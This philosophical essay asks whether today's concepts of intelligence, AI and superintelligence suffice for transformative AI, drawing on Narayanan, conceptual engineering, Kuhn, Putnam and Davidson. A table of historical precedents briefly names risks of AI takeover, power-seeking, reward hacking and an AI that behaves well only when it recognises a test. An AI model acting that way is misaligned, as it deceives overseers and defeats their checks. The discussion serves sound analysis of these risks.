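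Even if a word keeps its meaning when applied to AI, some of the usual inferences from it may fail. People who call a worker competent normally assume that the worker performs consistently, copes with small changes, notices mistakes and avoids disasters. Narayanan's team measured these aspects of reliability in AI agents separately from accuracy. Among models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

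Narayanan notes that an agent with 70% accuracy might do the same 70% of its tasks correctly every time, or might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. The second kind of agent would have less than a 3% chance of completing ten tasks in a row (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). This supports the view that existing concepts are enough, because "accurate" and "reliable" are both old words. But people had to notice that equally accurate agents could differ in reliability, and Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two kinds.

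### Historical precedents

If the effects of superintelligence resembled past events, people could describe them in familiar terms. One catalogue of precedents, which aims to show that fears about superintelligence extend patterns people have already seen, covers thirteen risks and gives several cases for each:

| Risk | One of the cases |
|---|---|
| A more capable AI takes over | Pizarro conquers the Inca Empire with a few hundred men |
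| AI seeks power whatever its goal | Revolutionaries with very different aims all seize the army, press and courts |
| AI turns on those who employ it | The Praetorian Guard auctions the Roman throne |
| AI maximises a measure at the expense of its purpose | Milk suppliers in China add melamine |
| AI acts too fast for people to control | Faulty trading software loses Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes |
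| AI rewrites people's values | Facebook's ranking system spreads hatred in Myanmar |
| Competitors neglect safety | Athletes take drugs because their rivals do |
| AI runs an economy based on suffering | Officials force people to gather rubber in the Congo Free State |
| Developers profit while others bear the risk | Companies sell leaded petrol |
| Leaders go ahead although they expect disaster | European powers mobilise in July 1914 |
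| Training selects for deception | Volkswagen cheats in emissions tests |
| AI becomes too important to switch off | Governments rescue failing banks |
| AI drifts from its original goals | Harvard, founded to train Puritan ministers, becomes secular |

In the milk case, buyers wanted protein but tested for nitrogen, which protein contains. Suppliers watered milk down and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. The milk passed the test, but it damaged infants' kidneys and killed some of them. Reward hacking by an AI would follow the same pattern. The remedy for the milk is to test for protein itself, and the buyers knew what protein was. Developers who want an AI to promote human welfare have no comparable test. A general idea of cheating also would not have let Conitzer's ants imagine the anteater farm.

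Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. The car ran cleanly during the test and polluted much more on the road. If developers keep only the AI systems that pass their safety tests, they might similarly select one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Regulators could catch the cars by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads, because the software looked for the conditions of a known test. A superintelligence might recognise any test that people could devise. The concept of cheating would still describe its behaviour, but testing it in unexpected conditions would no longer expose the cheating.

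The catalogue names each risk first and then gives cases that fit it. The cases can come from any period of history and even from biology (some are fungi and tumours), so it would be surprising if any risk had no match. A danger with no precedent would probably not be on the list, so the list can't show that no such dangers exist. It also leaves out most of the cases that went well. The Praetorian Guard sold the throne, but the Swiss Guard has protected popes since 1506. To learn how often hired soldiers turn on their employers, someone would have to count the loyal ones too.

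These problems matter less if a precedent only has to show that something can happen. The melamine case is enough to show that people will cheat on a measure, and the incentive to do so doesn't depend on being human. A familiar category can also cover things that nobody has foreseen. The catalogue suggests that AI might discover sights or ideas that affect people more strongly than any drug. This possibility is easy to understand, but understanding it wouldn't help a regulator recognise such a sight or idea.

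### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the comparison with past technologies in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi also criticize that idea in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a scandal that Vinge's picture still shapes the debate.

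In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their thesis is about how AI comes to affect society. Companies develop models and turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws adapt. Most of the effects come late in this process, so people have many chances to influence them. Better models don't remove the later delays. New medical treatments, for example, often need clinical trials that involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

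Narayanan also argues that what people can do depends much more on learning and tools than on biology. People today have no better brains than people in the ancient past, but would seem superintelligent to them. In his view, AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. He compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that lifts the load. But a crane operator can see where the load is, while someone supervising an AI whose reasoning they couldn't follow might not know whether it had done what they asked.

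The latest version of the view takes a possible break with the past more seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI improves. They don't treat these limits as fixed, and ask, for example, whether drug testing could be faster. They also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Four months earlier, Narayanan had said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement might cause.

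This condition brings them closer to their critics. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides broadly agree that AI is a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, but they disagree about what happens next. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

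Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. A claim that weak could be true and still guide few decisions, but they also make predictions that could fail. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly teams using simple automated tools. They add, reasonably, that better AI will often improve human forecasting too. But if the human teams may use increasingly capable AI, it becomes hard to say what result would prove the prediction wrong.

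They defend existing concepts only for as far ahead as they think people can usefully plan. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They say they don't know what will come after the world they describe. They also see their dispute with *AI 2027* as one between worldviews whose different assumptions and vocabularies make it hard for the two sides to understand each other. Kuhn said something similar about rival scientific theories.

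Narayanan does not think all of today's words for AI are good enough. "AGI" can mean AI that is humanlike across a range of abilities, or AI that can do a range of economically valuable work. He separates both meanings from recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, and says none of the four implies any of the others. He compares AI researchers to explorers sailing to Hawaii, who could use one name for all the islands from far away but need a name for each as they get closer.

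## The view that today's words for AI should be revised or dropped

Narayanan wants more words for AI. Other critics want to change what the existing words mean or stop using them. Those who want to revise a word such as "intelligence" think it serves a purpose and would serve it better with a different meaning. Those who want to drop "AI" and "superintelligence" think these words name no coherent kind of thing and remain in use largely because they help companies and governments gain money or power.

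### How to revise a concept

Revisers practise conceptual engineering. The philosopher of technology van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, draws four steps from recent case studies:

1. Describe how people currently understand the concept.
2. State its function, meaning what people use it for.
3. Find where it fails to serve that function.
4. Propose a new version that would serve it better.

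He suggests then trying out the new version and adjusting it. People also have to start using it, and some philosophers doubt that anyone has enough control over language to make that happen.

One case study concerns control of self-driving cars. Control usually means being able to causally influence an outcome, and people use the concept to reduce risk and to decide who is responsible for an accident. But a passenger who could have grabbed the wheel had some influence over a crash even if there was no time to react. Counting this as control makes nobody safer and may put the blame on the wrong person. The proposed replacement, "meaningful human control", requires the car to respond to a person's reasons and requires designers to make sure that others can trace what the car does back to that person.

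People sometimes choose to improve a concept, as the word "engineering" suggests. The philosopher Sally Haslanger, for example, proposed new meanings for "woman" and "man" to help the fight against gender inequality. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, argue that technology more often forces the change. A new machine stops a concept from working, and people alter their concepts to recover what they had before, a process Hopster and Löhr call adaptation. "Brain death" would have been no improvement in 1940, because doctors had no patients to apply it to. Similarly, people now ask whether AI systems are agents or objects because the systems exist and the law treats agents and objects differently.

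Hopster and Löhr accept that people can adapt their concepts to a disruption they expect. Adapting in advance is harder, because the third step is to find where a concept fails, and nobody can examine how "agent" fails for a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Revisers have much more evidence when they study the AI systems people already use.

### Concepts that nobody can redesign

Van de Poel argues that some concepts are much harder to engineer than others. A specific concept has a well-defined function in a particular practice. "Closed-loop control", for example, is an engineering term for control that uses feedback, as in a thermostat. A generic concept, such as control itself, has many functions in many practices. The difference is one of degree, but van de Poel thinks that deliberately redesigning a very generic concept is unworkable or illegitimate, and often both. He gives four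 reasons:

- It has no single function by which to judge a new version.
- Changing it also changes the concepts connected to it. Control, for instance, is connected to responsibility, autonomy and democracy.
- Nobody controls how everyone else uses it.
- Nobody has clear authority to change it. Van de Poel thinks that a government that tried might be acting in an authoritarian way.

He wants people to keep generic concepts, which they can apply to a new situation before anyone has worked out a specific concept for it.

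His main example is brain death. He rejects Marchiori and Scharp's reading, on which experts changed the meaning of "death". In his view, the Harvard committee succeeded because it left the generic concepts of life and death alone and designed a specific concept for comatose patients. This helps explain why hospitals adopted the specific concept so quickly. But the committee's new criterion was a criterion for death, so the specific concept never fully separated from the generic one, and families still go to court over it.

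"Intelligence", "agent", "goal" and "control" are generic concepts. "AGI" and "superintelligence" are closer to specific concepts, since specialists introduced them for particular discussions. If van de Poel is right, researchers have some chance of replacing "AGI" in their own work but little chance of changing what everyone means by "intelligence".

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) propose a revision that affects all three words. Building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, they criticise what they call the linear model of intelligence. On this model, AI moves up a single scale from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, through human-level AGI to superintelligence.

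They think "human-level" is a poor standard. It changes as machines improve. For example, people stopped treating chess as a peak of human intellect once machines had mastered it. It is also vague, because there is no agreed way to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses. And it favours whatever humans are good at, even though apes presumably have general intelligence too, and humans have little working memory and are slow at arithmetic.

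Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. This resembles a well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, discuss in detail. Legg and Hutter turn theirs into a single number:

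intelligence = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + …

Each V is how well the system does in one environment, and each w is the weight given to that environment. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that there are no correct weights. Some invented figures show why this matters:

| | Person | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved, out of 100 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Everyday scenes described correctly, out of 100 | 90 | 50 | 95 |
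| Average with equal weights | 65 | 70 | 92.5 |
| Average with scenes weighted three times as heavily | 77.5 | 60 | 93.75 |

System A is above human level on one weighting and below it on the other, and nothing about the system determines which weighting to use. System B beats the person on any weighting, because it is better at each task. The argument is much stronger against "AGI", when that means human-level AI, than against "superintelligence", because a system that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains would rank above them without anyone having to agree on the weights.

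Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely more on a prediction in their argument against the concept of superintelligence. They expect that as long as AI is built differently from a brain, it will keep some weaknesses that people lack. Even if they are right, a system with a few weaknesses could still exceed people in *virtually* all domains.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose the terms "familiar intelligence" and "strange intelligence". An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles our own. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do, and inwardly familiar if it also works the same way. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is stranger than either, because it has a different structure and no evolved needs. They prefer these terms, which openly take humans as the point of comparison, to a scale that does so while appearing objective.

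They apply the idea to image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. A change too slight for people to notice can make a program give a picture an absurd label. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. But experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack intelligence.

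In practice, the revision rules out inferring a lack of general intelligence from a ridiculous mistake, or its presence from a high IQ test score. IQ scores may go along with wider abilities in people, but that doesn't mean they do in AI systems. The revision is less helpful about which inferences to make instead. An engineer who learns that a system has strange intelligence knows to expect surprising failures, but not where to look for them.

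### Whether "intelligence" names one thing

Oldenburg and colleagues describe a dispute over what, if anything, the word "intelligence" refers to. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity found in different systems. They think science can discover what it is and that people can meaningfully compare systems by how much of it they have. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a kind of creature and its surroundings, and no common scale for measuring them.

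Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have travelled. This works well on open ground, but landmarks work better in a forest. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate. Realists reply that both methods are approximate solutions to the same problem of finding a good path with limited information. Pluralists answer that human observers invented this common problem and attributed it to the ants.

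The dispute affects how researchers read the same results:

| Evidence or decision | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve steadily as they grow | They are approaching general intelligence | They are getting better at the tests people chose |
| A model plans badly | Engineers need to add a missing component | Its cognition differs in kind from ours |
| Main risk | Superintelligence | Different harms in different settings |
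| Regulation | By general capability | By use |

These are the ends of a spectrum. A researcher in between might think intelligence is one thing but test abilities separately because no good overall measure exists yet. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are also in between, since they reject a common scale but apply one definition to apes, people and machines.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralists judge each creature by its success in its own surroundings, every surviving species counts as intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that it would then be better to ask how dangerous a system is to others, or how efficient it is. A consistent pluralist may therefore end up dropping the word "intelligent". Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem because they still allow that some intelligences are more general than others.

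In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests dividing the word "intelligence" into separate words instead. Nguyen cites a collection of some 70 definitions of intelligence and doubts that anyone will find a universal one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers large language models intelligent, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said that AI isn't as smart as a house cat. Nguyen thinks Hinton is judging what the systems do and LeCun is judging how well they reason and plan. Using separate words for these, Nguyen argues, would make their disagreement more precise.

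How useful separate words are depends partly on how strongly abilities correlate across AI systems, which researchers can measure. If abilities rise and fall together, a single number predicts a lot about a system, and the realists' concept is useful even if its weights are somewhat arbitrary. If they vary independently, a single number leaves out most of what people need to know. The correlation could change as developers build new kinds of system.

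### The case for dropping "AI"

Emily Bender, whose view of language Rees disputes, makes the fullest case against the term "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced it in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They needed a name that would cover several different problems, appeal to funders and set their work apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Today people use the term for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend products and match faces.

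According to Bender, putting different tasks under the one name "AI" makes it look as though a single flexible technology does them all. Sellers can then use a fluent chatbot to make an unrelated product seem more credible. The term also helps people avoid responsibility. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public contracts. Bender objects that those decisions take judgement, which voters elected officials to exercise.

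The claim that these are all separate, purpose-built systems was more convincing before large language models. Nguyen notes that current systems can solve research-level mathematics problems and speak hundreds of languages. Bender is right that the term covers very different things, since a protein program and a face-matching program still have little in common with these systems. But part of what the term covers is now one technology with many uses.

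A term can also be useful without naming a single kind of thing. Gardeners find "weed" useful, although weeds have no common biology. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, makes a similar point about AI using Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. Members of a group can be connected by overlapping similarities even if they share no one essential feature. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has treated privacy this way, as a cluster of different protections. If lawyers can work with such a concept of privacy, the lack of a single definition isn't enough reason for them to drop "AI".

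Sinha objects more to the words that AI researchers borrowed from the study of minds and brains, such as "neural network" and "learn". He thinks these words falsely equate statistical methods with biological thought. He criticises "hallucination" as a word for a chatbot's false statements, drawing on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. A person who hallucinates normally perceives the world correctly and is having a lapse, whereas a language model produces true and false statements in the same way, by choosing likely continuations of a text. A false statement therefore need not be a malfunction.

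This is a good reason to avoid the word, which leads people to expect that the system normally checks what it writes against the world. Sinha goes further and concludes that a language model has no concept of truth. That doesn't follow, since people's true and false beliefs also come from the same kind of brain activity.

Scientists have also borrowed words for machines to describe brains. Bender describes how people have repeatedly explained the brain in terms of the technology of their time. Descartes compared the nervous system to water-driven machinery, Herbert Spencer used the piano, and later writers used telephone wiring before settling on the computer. Borrowing in both directions can make brains and machines sound alike before anyone has compared them.

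### The case for dropping "superintelligence"

James O'Sullivan, who works on technology and culture at University College Cork, makes a political case against talk of superintelligence in his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025). He calls such talk "a strategy for power" and argues that when the heads of AI companies warn of a catastrophe, they present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it and draw attention away from harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers.

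He thinks the vocabulary makes superintelligence seem inevitable. "AI" gave way to "artificial general intelligence", and "superintelligence" then looked like the natural next step. The word "alignment" implies that superhuman AI will exist and that controlling it is a technical problem rather than a political one. People now talk about "compute" (computing power) as a resource to stockpile, like oil.

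O'Sullivan gives good reasons to ask who benefits from these words, but a word can benefit someone and still describe something real. He concedes that abstract work on superintelligence has clarified questions about control and long-term risk, which would be surprising if the concept were useless.

Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, argues that the concept of superintelligence is confused. People notice that a program can think thirty moves ahead in a game where they can think only two, and infer that intelligence as a whole could have a "super" version. Rao replies that a printed bus timetable arguably thinks 1,000 moves ahead. The example shows that nobody should infer superintelligence from a single measure. It is a weaker objection to a definition that requires a system to exceed people in virtually all domains, because a timetable does only one thing. Rao also grants that such words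 may point towards something real, much as a sailor who packs a spear for dragons may find it useful against sharks.

### What revisers and droppers can say to each other

Revisers can reply that dropping a word doesn't remove the need for it. A government that wants to regulate a group of systems has to say which ones it means. "Face-matching software" is a good name for one group, but a name that covered everything a chatbot does would be nearly as broad as "AI". Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn that people with too narrow an idea of intelligence might overlook a highly capable system that thinks in an unfamiliar way.

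Those who want to drop today's words can reply that "strange intelligence" still encourages people to see a mind in the machine. Bender describes ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966 that turned users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, expected that people who knew how it worked would see that it understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. If fluent text has this effect, adding the word "strange" is unlikely to prevent it. O'Sullivan could add that a better definition would leave the same companies deciding what to build. Van de Poel partly agrees, because he regards any attempt to change a generic concept as political and doesn't think it should be left to experts alone.

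Bender and van de Poel differ less in their practical advice than in their arguments. Someone who follows Bender and writes "translation software" instead of "AI" replaces a generic concept with a specific one, the kind van de Poel thinks people can successfully engineer.

### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The lawyer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now.

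Trump's order skips most of the steps of conceptual engineering. His stated reason is that the technology is "not artificial, it's super" and that the new term is more accurate, but this doesn't identify anything that people couldn't do with the old word. The definition comes last. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

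The Harvard committee kept the word "dead" but changed the criteria for applying it, which changed what doctors could do. The order instead changes the word and keeps the criteria, so any duty or exemption that a statute attaches to artificial intelligence still applies to the same systems.

The new name does make some things harder to say, because "superintelligence" already had a much narrower meaning. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports a warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence is coming soon. In the government's vocabulary, superintelligence already exists and includes any translation software that an agency uses.

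The economist Glen Weyl uses "superintelligence" in another sense, to mean a collective system rather than a machine apart from people. He therefore said, in a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), that it has existed for thousands of years. So three people could agree that superintelligence needs careful oversight while one means a future machine, another all present AI, and the third something like human society. They could clear this up by defining the word, but short public warnings rarely include definitions.

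If Bender is right that a grand name makes products more credible, people should trust ordinary software more when it is called "Super Intelligence" than they did when it was called "AI". But people who keep seeing the name on unimpressive software may instead stop associating it with exceptional ability. Researchers could test this by describing the same product to different people under each name.

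The order has also had trouble getting people to adopt the new term. Trump has called people who don't use it "the enemy", but Giella found in December, more than two months after the order, that some federal agencies were still writing "AI". This happened even though a president has far more control over the language of federal agencies than a philosopher has over anyone's.

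## Whether understanding survives a change of concepts

Trump's order changed a word but not the concept. Scientists have more often kept words such as "planet" and "force" while changing what they mean. Since the 1960s, historians and philosophers have argued about whether people on either side of such a change can understand each other. If they can't, people who live with a superintelligence may not understand plans written today, and nobody today could understand what those people will know.

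### Kuhn on normal science and revolutions

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn held that scientists spend most of their time on what he called normal science, in which they use a shared paradigm to solve puzzles. A paradigm includes accepted theories and model solutions that students learn to imitate. A result that doesn't fit is an anomaly, but scientists don't treat every anomaly as evidence against the paradigm. If they can't resolve important anomalies, they lose confidence in the paradigm and consider alternatives. In a revolution, they replace the old paradigm with a new one.

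Brown (2016), in *Philosophy of Science circa 1950–2000*, argues that productive research would be impossible if scientists didn't protect some assumptions in this way. In the nineteenth century, Uranus and Mercury both strayed from the orbits astronomers had calculated. Brown points out that these orbits were anomalies only because Newton's theory had led astronomers to expect different ones. For Uranus, astronomers kept Newton's laws, worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and found Neptune there in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

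Astronomers couldn't tell that one anomaly called for a new fact and the other for new concepts until they had the answers. Brown thinks philosophers lost interest in this subject partly because nobody could give an acceptable account of when scientists should drop an assumption they have protected. People who want to revise today's words for AI also lack an account of when to do so.

Kuhn took the word "incommensurable" from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. In 1962, he used the word for nearly everything that changes in a scientific revolution, including which problems scientists think are worth solving, what their words mean and even what they see. *Perceptual Change in the Chemical Revolution* disputes the claim about seeing, arguing that perception played no important part in the quarrel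 over oxygen and that much of what chemists did stayed the same. Kuhn also came to think he had gone too far, and his *Dubbing and Redubbing* limits the idea to failures of translation.

### Categories that cut across each other

This later version is about taxonomies, or systems of kinds. An old theory and a new one may sort the same things into groups that cut across each other. One of Kuhn's examples is the sorting of motions into those that need a force and those that don't:

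| Motion | For an Aristotelian | For a Newtonian |
|---|---|---|
| A thrown stone in flight | Forced | Forced |
| A falling stone | Free | Forced |
| A spinning top | Free | Forced |
| Steady motion in a straight line | Forced | Free |

A translator could list the motions that Aristotelians counted as forced, but the list wouldn't show why they belonged together. A physicist can't add the old word to the new vocabulary either, because a falling stone would then be both forced and free. Historians learn both vocabularies, but Kuhn points out that they have to keep them apart and make clear which one they are using.

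Kuhn also explains why words tend to change in groups. Physics students don't learn "mass" from a definition. They learn it together with "force" and "weight", from examples and from laws such as these two:

force = mass × acceleration

gravitational force = G × mass₁ × mass₂ ÷ distance²

One student might learn from Newton's second law that mass is the force on a body divided by the acceleration it produces, and then treat the law of gravity as a discovery. Another might learn mass as the quantity that gravity depends on, and treat the second law as the discovery. They would agree about every ordinary case and might never notice the difference. But if the moon strayed from its predicted path, the first student would consider changing the law of gravity, and the other student would consider changing Newton's second law. Kuhn thinks neither could give up both laws and still mean the same thing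 by "mass".

Something similar may happen with "intelligent". One person might learn the word mostly from examples of people who solve hard problems, and another mostly from examples of people who cope well with everyday life. They could agree about nearly everyone they know and still disagree about a machine that does only one of these things. This supports the third camp's view that today's words for AI need revising, but van de Poel points out that changing one of them would affect others.

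A concept can change without making theories incommensurable. Gouvêa and Brigandt describe work by Hanne Andersen, Peter Barker and Xiang Chen, who borrow the idea of a "frame" from psychology to represent what a concept contains. They argue that frames can capture a clear change in a concept, such as the concept of a planet's orbit, without incommensurability.

Paul Feyerabend published his own version of incommensurability in the same year as Kuhn's book. In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, Feyerabend argues that scientists who adopt a new general theory replace the old theory's whole account of what exists, and that even their observation reports change in meaning. Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, recalls that he used the term "incommensurability" more broadly but Feyerabend made more sweeping claims.

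Feyerabend's example is impetus, the inner force that medieval philosophers thought kept a thrown object moving. Impetus differs from momentum, even though mass times velocity measures both, because impetus was meant to cause the motion, whereas momentum results from it. In Newton's theory, an object moving steadily through empty space has no acceleration, so the force on it is zero and there is no force to call impetus. Feyerabend rightly concludes that nobody can define impetus in Newton's terms, but he also explains it clearly to modern readers in ordinary language. People who accept a theory can therefore easily learn a concept that has no place in it.

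### Phlogiston and oxygen

The chemical revolution of the 1770s and 1780s is a good test of these ideas because chemists on both sides worked with the same substances. For much of the eighteenth century, chemists thought that anything that could burn contained a substance called phlogiston, and that burning released it into the air. They thought a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold, and that many metals turn to powder, or calx, when heated in air because they lose their phlogiston. Heating the calx with charcoal, which they took to be rich in phlogiston, turned it back into metal. They could also explain why metals resemble each other more than their ores do, since all metals would contain phlogiston. Chemists who gave up phlogiston lost this explanation and for a long time had nothing to replace it.

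In 1774, Joseph Priestley heated the calx of mercury and collected the gas that came off. *Chemical Revolution*, a set of university lecture slides, reports that candles flared in the gas, charcoal glowed brighter, and mice that had just suffocated revived. Priestley thought the gas could take up more phlogiston than ordinary air because it contained less to begin with, so he called it "dephlogisticated air".

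Antoine Lavoisier gave the gas its modern name, oxygen, and reversed the explanation by arguing that a burning substance takes something from the air. When 100 grams of mercury turn to calx, they gain about 8 grams, which makes sense if the metal has absorbed a gas but is hard to explain if it has lost phlogiston. Hasok Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* notes that, according to Philip Kitcher, neither theory clearly fitted the evidence better at first. Kitcher thinks the phlogiston theory failed because its supporters couldn't deal with new evidence in the 1780s, especially about weights. If so, the two sides shared enough concepts to settle their dispute, since both could measure weight. This supports the second camp, at least on whether people can use existing concepts to recognise that a theory has failed.

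Kitcher also addressed what Priestley was talking about, arguing in a 1978 paper that "dephlogisticated air" referred to different things on different occasions. When Priestley reported that his chest felt light after breathing it, he meant the gas in his apparatus, which was oxygen. When he meant whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air, he was referring to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. A modern reader can therefore work out which sense Priestley had in mind in each of his statements and find that many of them are true.

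Kuhn denied that Kitcher's method amounts to translation. Priestley used a family of related words, such as "phlogiston", "phlogisticated" and "dephlogisticated". A modern version would use "oxygen" in one place and have no equivalent in another, so readers would have to learn the phlogiston theory to see why he thought his statements supported each other. That is a good objection to calling the method translation, but it isn't a reason to think modern readers can't understand Priestley, because the phlogiston theory isn't hard to learn.

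Lavoisier's concept of oxygen wasn't today's concept either. In a prologue on *The Historicity of Epistemic Objects*, Chang explains that Lavoisier thought oxygen gas consisted of caloric, a supposed substance of heat, and the essence of acidity. "Oxygen" comes from Greek words for "acid-former", and Lavoisier and three colleagues included it in a system of chemical names they published in 1787. By 1810, Humphry Davy had shown that hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen. Chemists dropped Lavoisier's theory of acids but kept the word, which they could still apply to the same gas. This example should encourage people who want to redesign the vocabulary of AI, because the chemists deliberately replaced a whole set of words and an error in one of the new ones did little lasting harm. But they had a new theory to guide them and samples of most of the things they were naming.

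### Whether a word can keep its reference

Kitcher drew on the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. On this theory, people can fix what a word refers to by pointing at samples. Later speakers learn the word from earlier ones and use it for the same kind of thing, even if their beliefs about that thing are wrong.

Putnam, in *The Meaning of 'Meaning'*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth except that its lakes and seas contain a different liquid, XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart, so a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts. Putnam argues that the Earth man's word "water" still referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, because those were the liquids that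 their communities had been calling "water".

If "intelligent" works the same way, it refers to whatever people and clever animals have in common, even if nobody yet knows what that is. A machine that shared it would be intelligent in the old sense, however strange it seemed. This would support the view that existing concepts are enough to describe transformative AI.

Kuhn doubts that even "water" works as Putnam says. H₂O can be ice or steam, but in 1750 chemists thought water was essentially liquid. Putnam's theory depends on what makes two samples the same kind of thing, and chemists changed this in the 1780s when they stopped treating solids, liquids and gases as different chemical kinds. Kuhn thinks the theory works much better for "gold", because people have applied that word to nearly the same samples throughout history. It works worse for "planet", because astronomers before Copernicus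 counted the sun and moon as planets but not the earth.

Putnam also rejected Kripke's idea that substances have essences. McDowell argues in *Externalism without Essentialism* that without essences, Putnam can't guarantee that scientific words keep their reference when theories change. Gouvêa and Brigandt add that philosophers used the causal theory this way because of abstract commitments to scientific realism, not because of the history of concepts.

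Pluralists about intelligence would say that the word is more like "planet" than "gold", because its samples don't share a single underlying nature. "Superintelligence" has no agreed samples yet, so people have to fix its reference by description, as Priestley did when he spoke of air without phlogiston.

A word can also keep its reference without giving its users much understanding. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because other people can tell the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. People could use words for an AI's concepts in the same way, relying on the AI to say what the words apply to. They could then ask questions about things they didn't understand, but they would find it hard to check the answers unless they learned the concepts themselves, as Putnam could learn to recognise elms.

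### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, doubts that the idea of radically different conceptual schemes makes sense. He identifies a scheme with a language, or a set of languages that people can translate into each other, so two people have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. He points out that Kuhn himself uses "our post-revolutionary idiom" to describe what things were like before a revolution.

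If translation failed completely, observers would need some other reason to think that they had found a language. One suggestion is that something counts as a language if it organises the world or experience. Davidson replies that someone can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it. To organise the world, a language must pick out things in the world, and if observers recognise the same things, they can translate a good deal of the language.

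Another suggestion is that a language or theory fits all the possible evidence. Davidson thinks this only means that it is true. An alien scheme would then have to be largely true but impossible to translate, and he argues that we have no idea of truth that is independent of translation. He relies on a test by the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for German, stated in English, should produce a statement like this for every German sentence:

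"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half translates the German sentence. Observers who could not translate any of an alien language could not write such statements for it, so they would have no grounds for calling it largely true.

Davidson also imagines that people can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and that a Saturnian offers to translate Plutonian for them. He asks how they would know that the Saturnian was really translating, or even that they had understood the offer. People would have a similar problem if one AI offered to explain the thoughts of a more advanced one.

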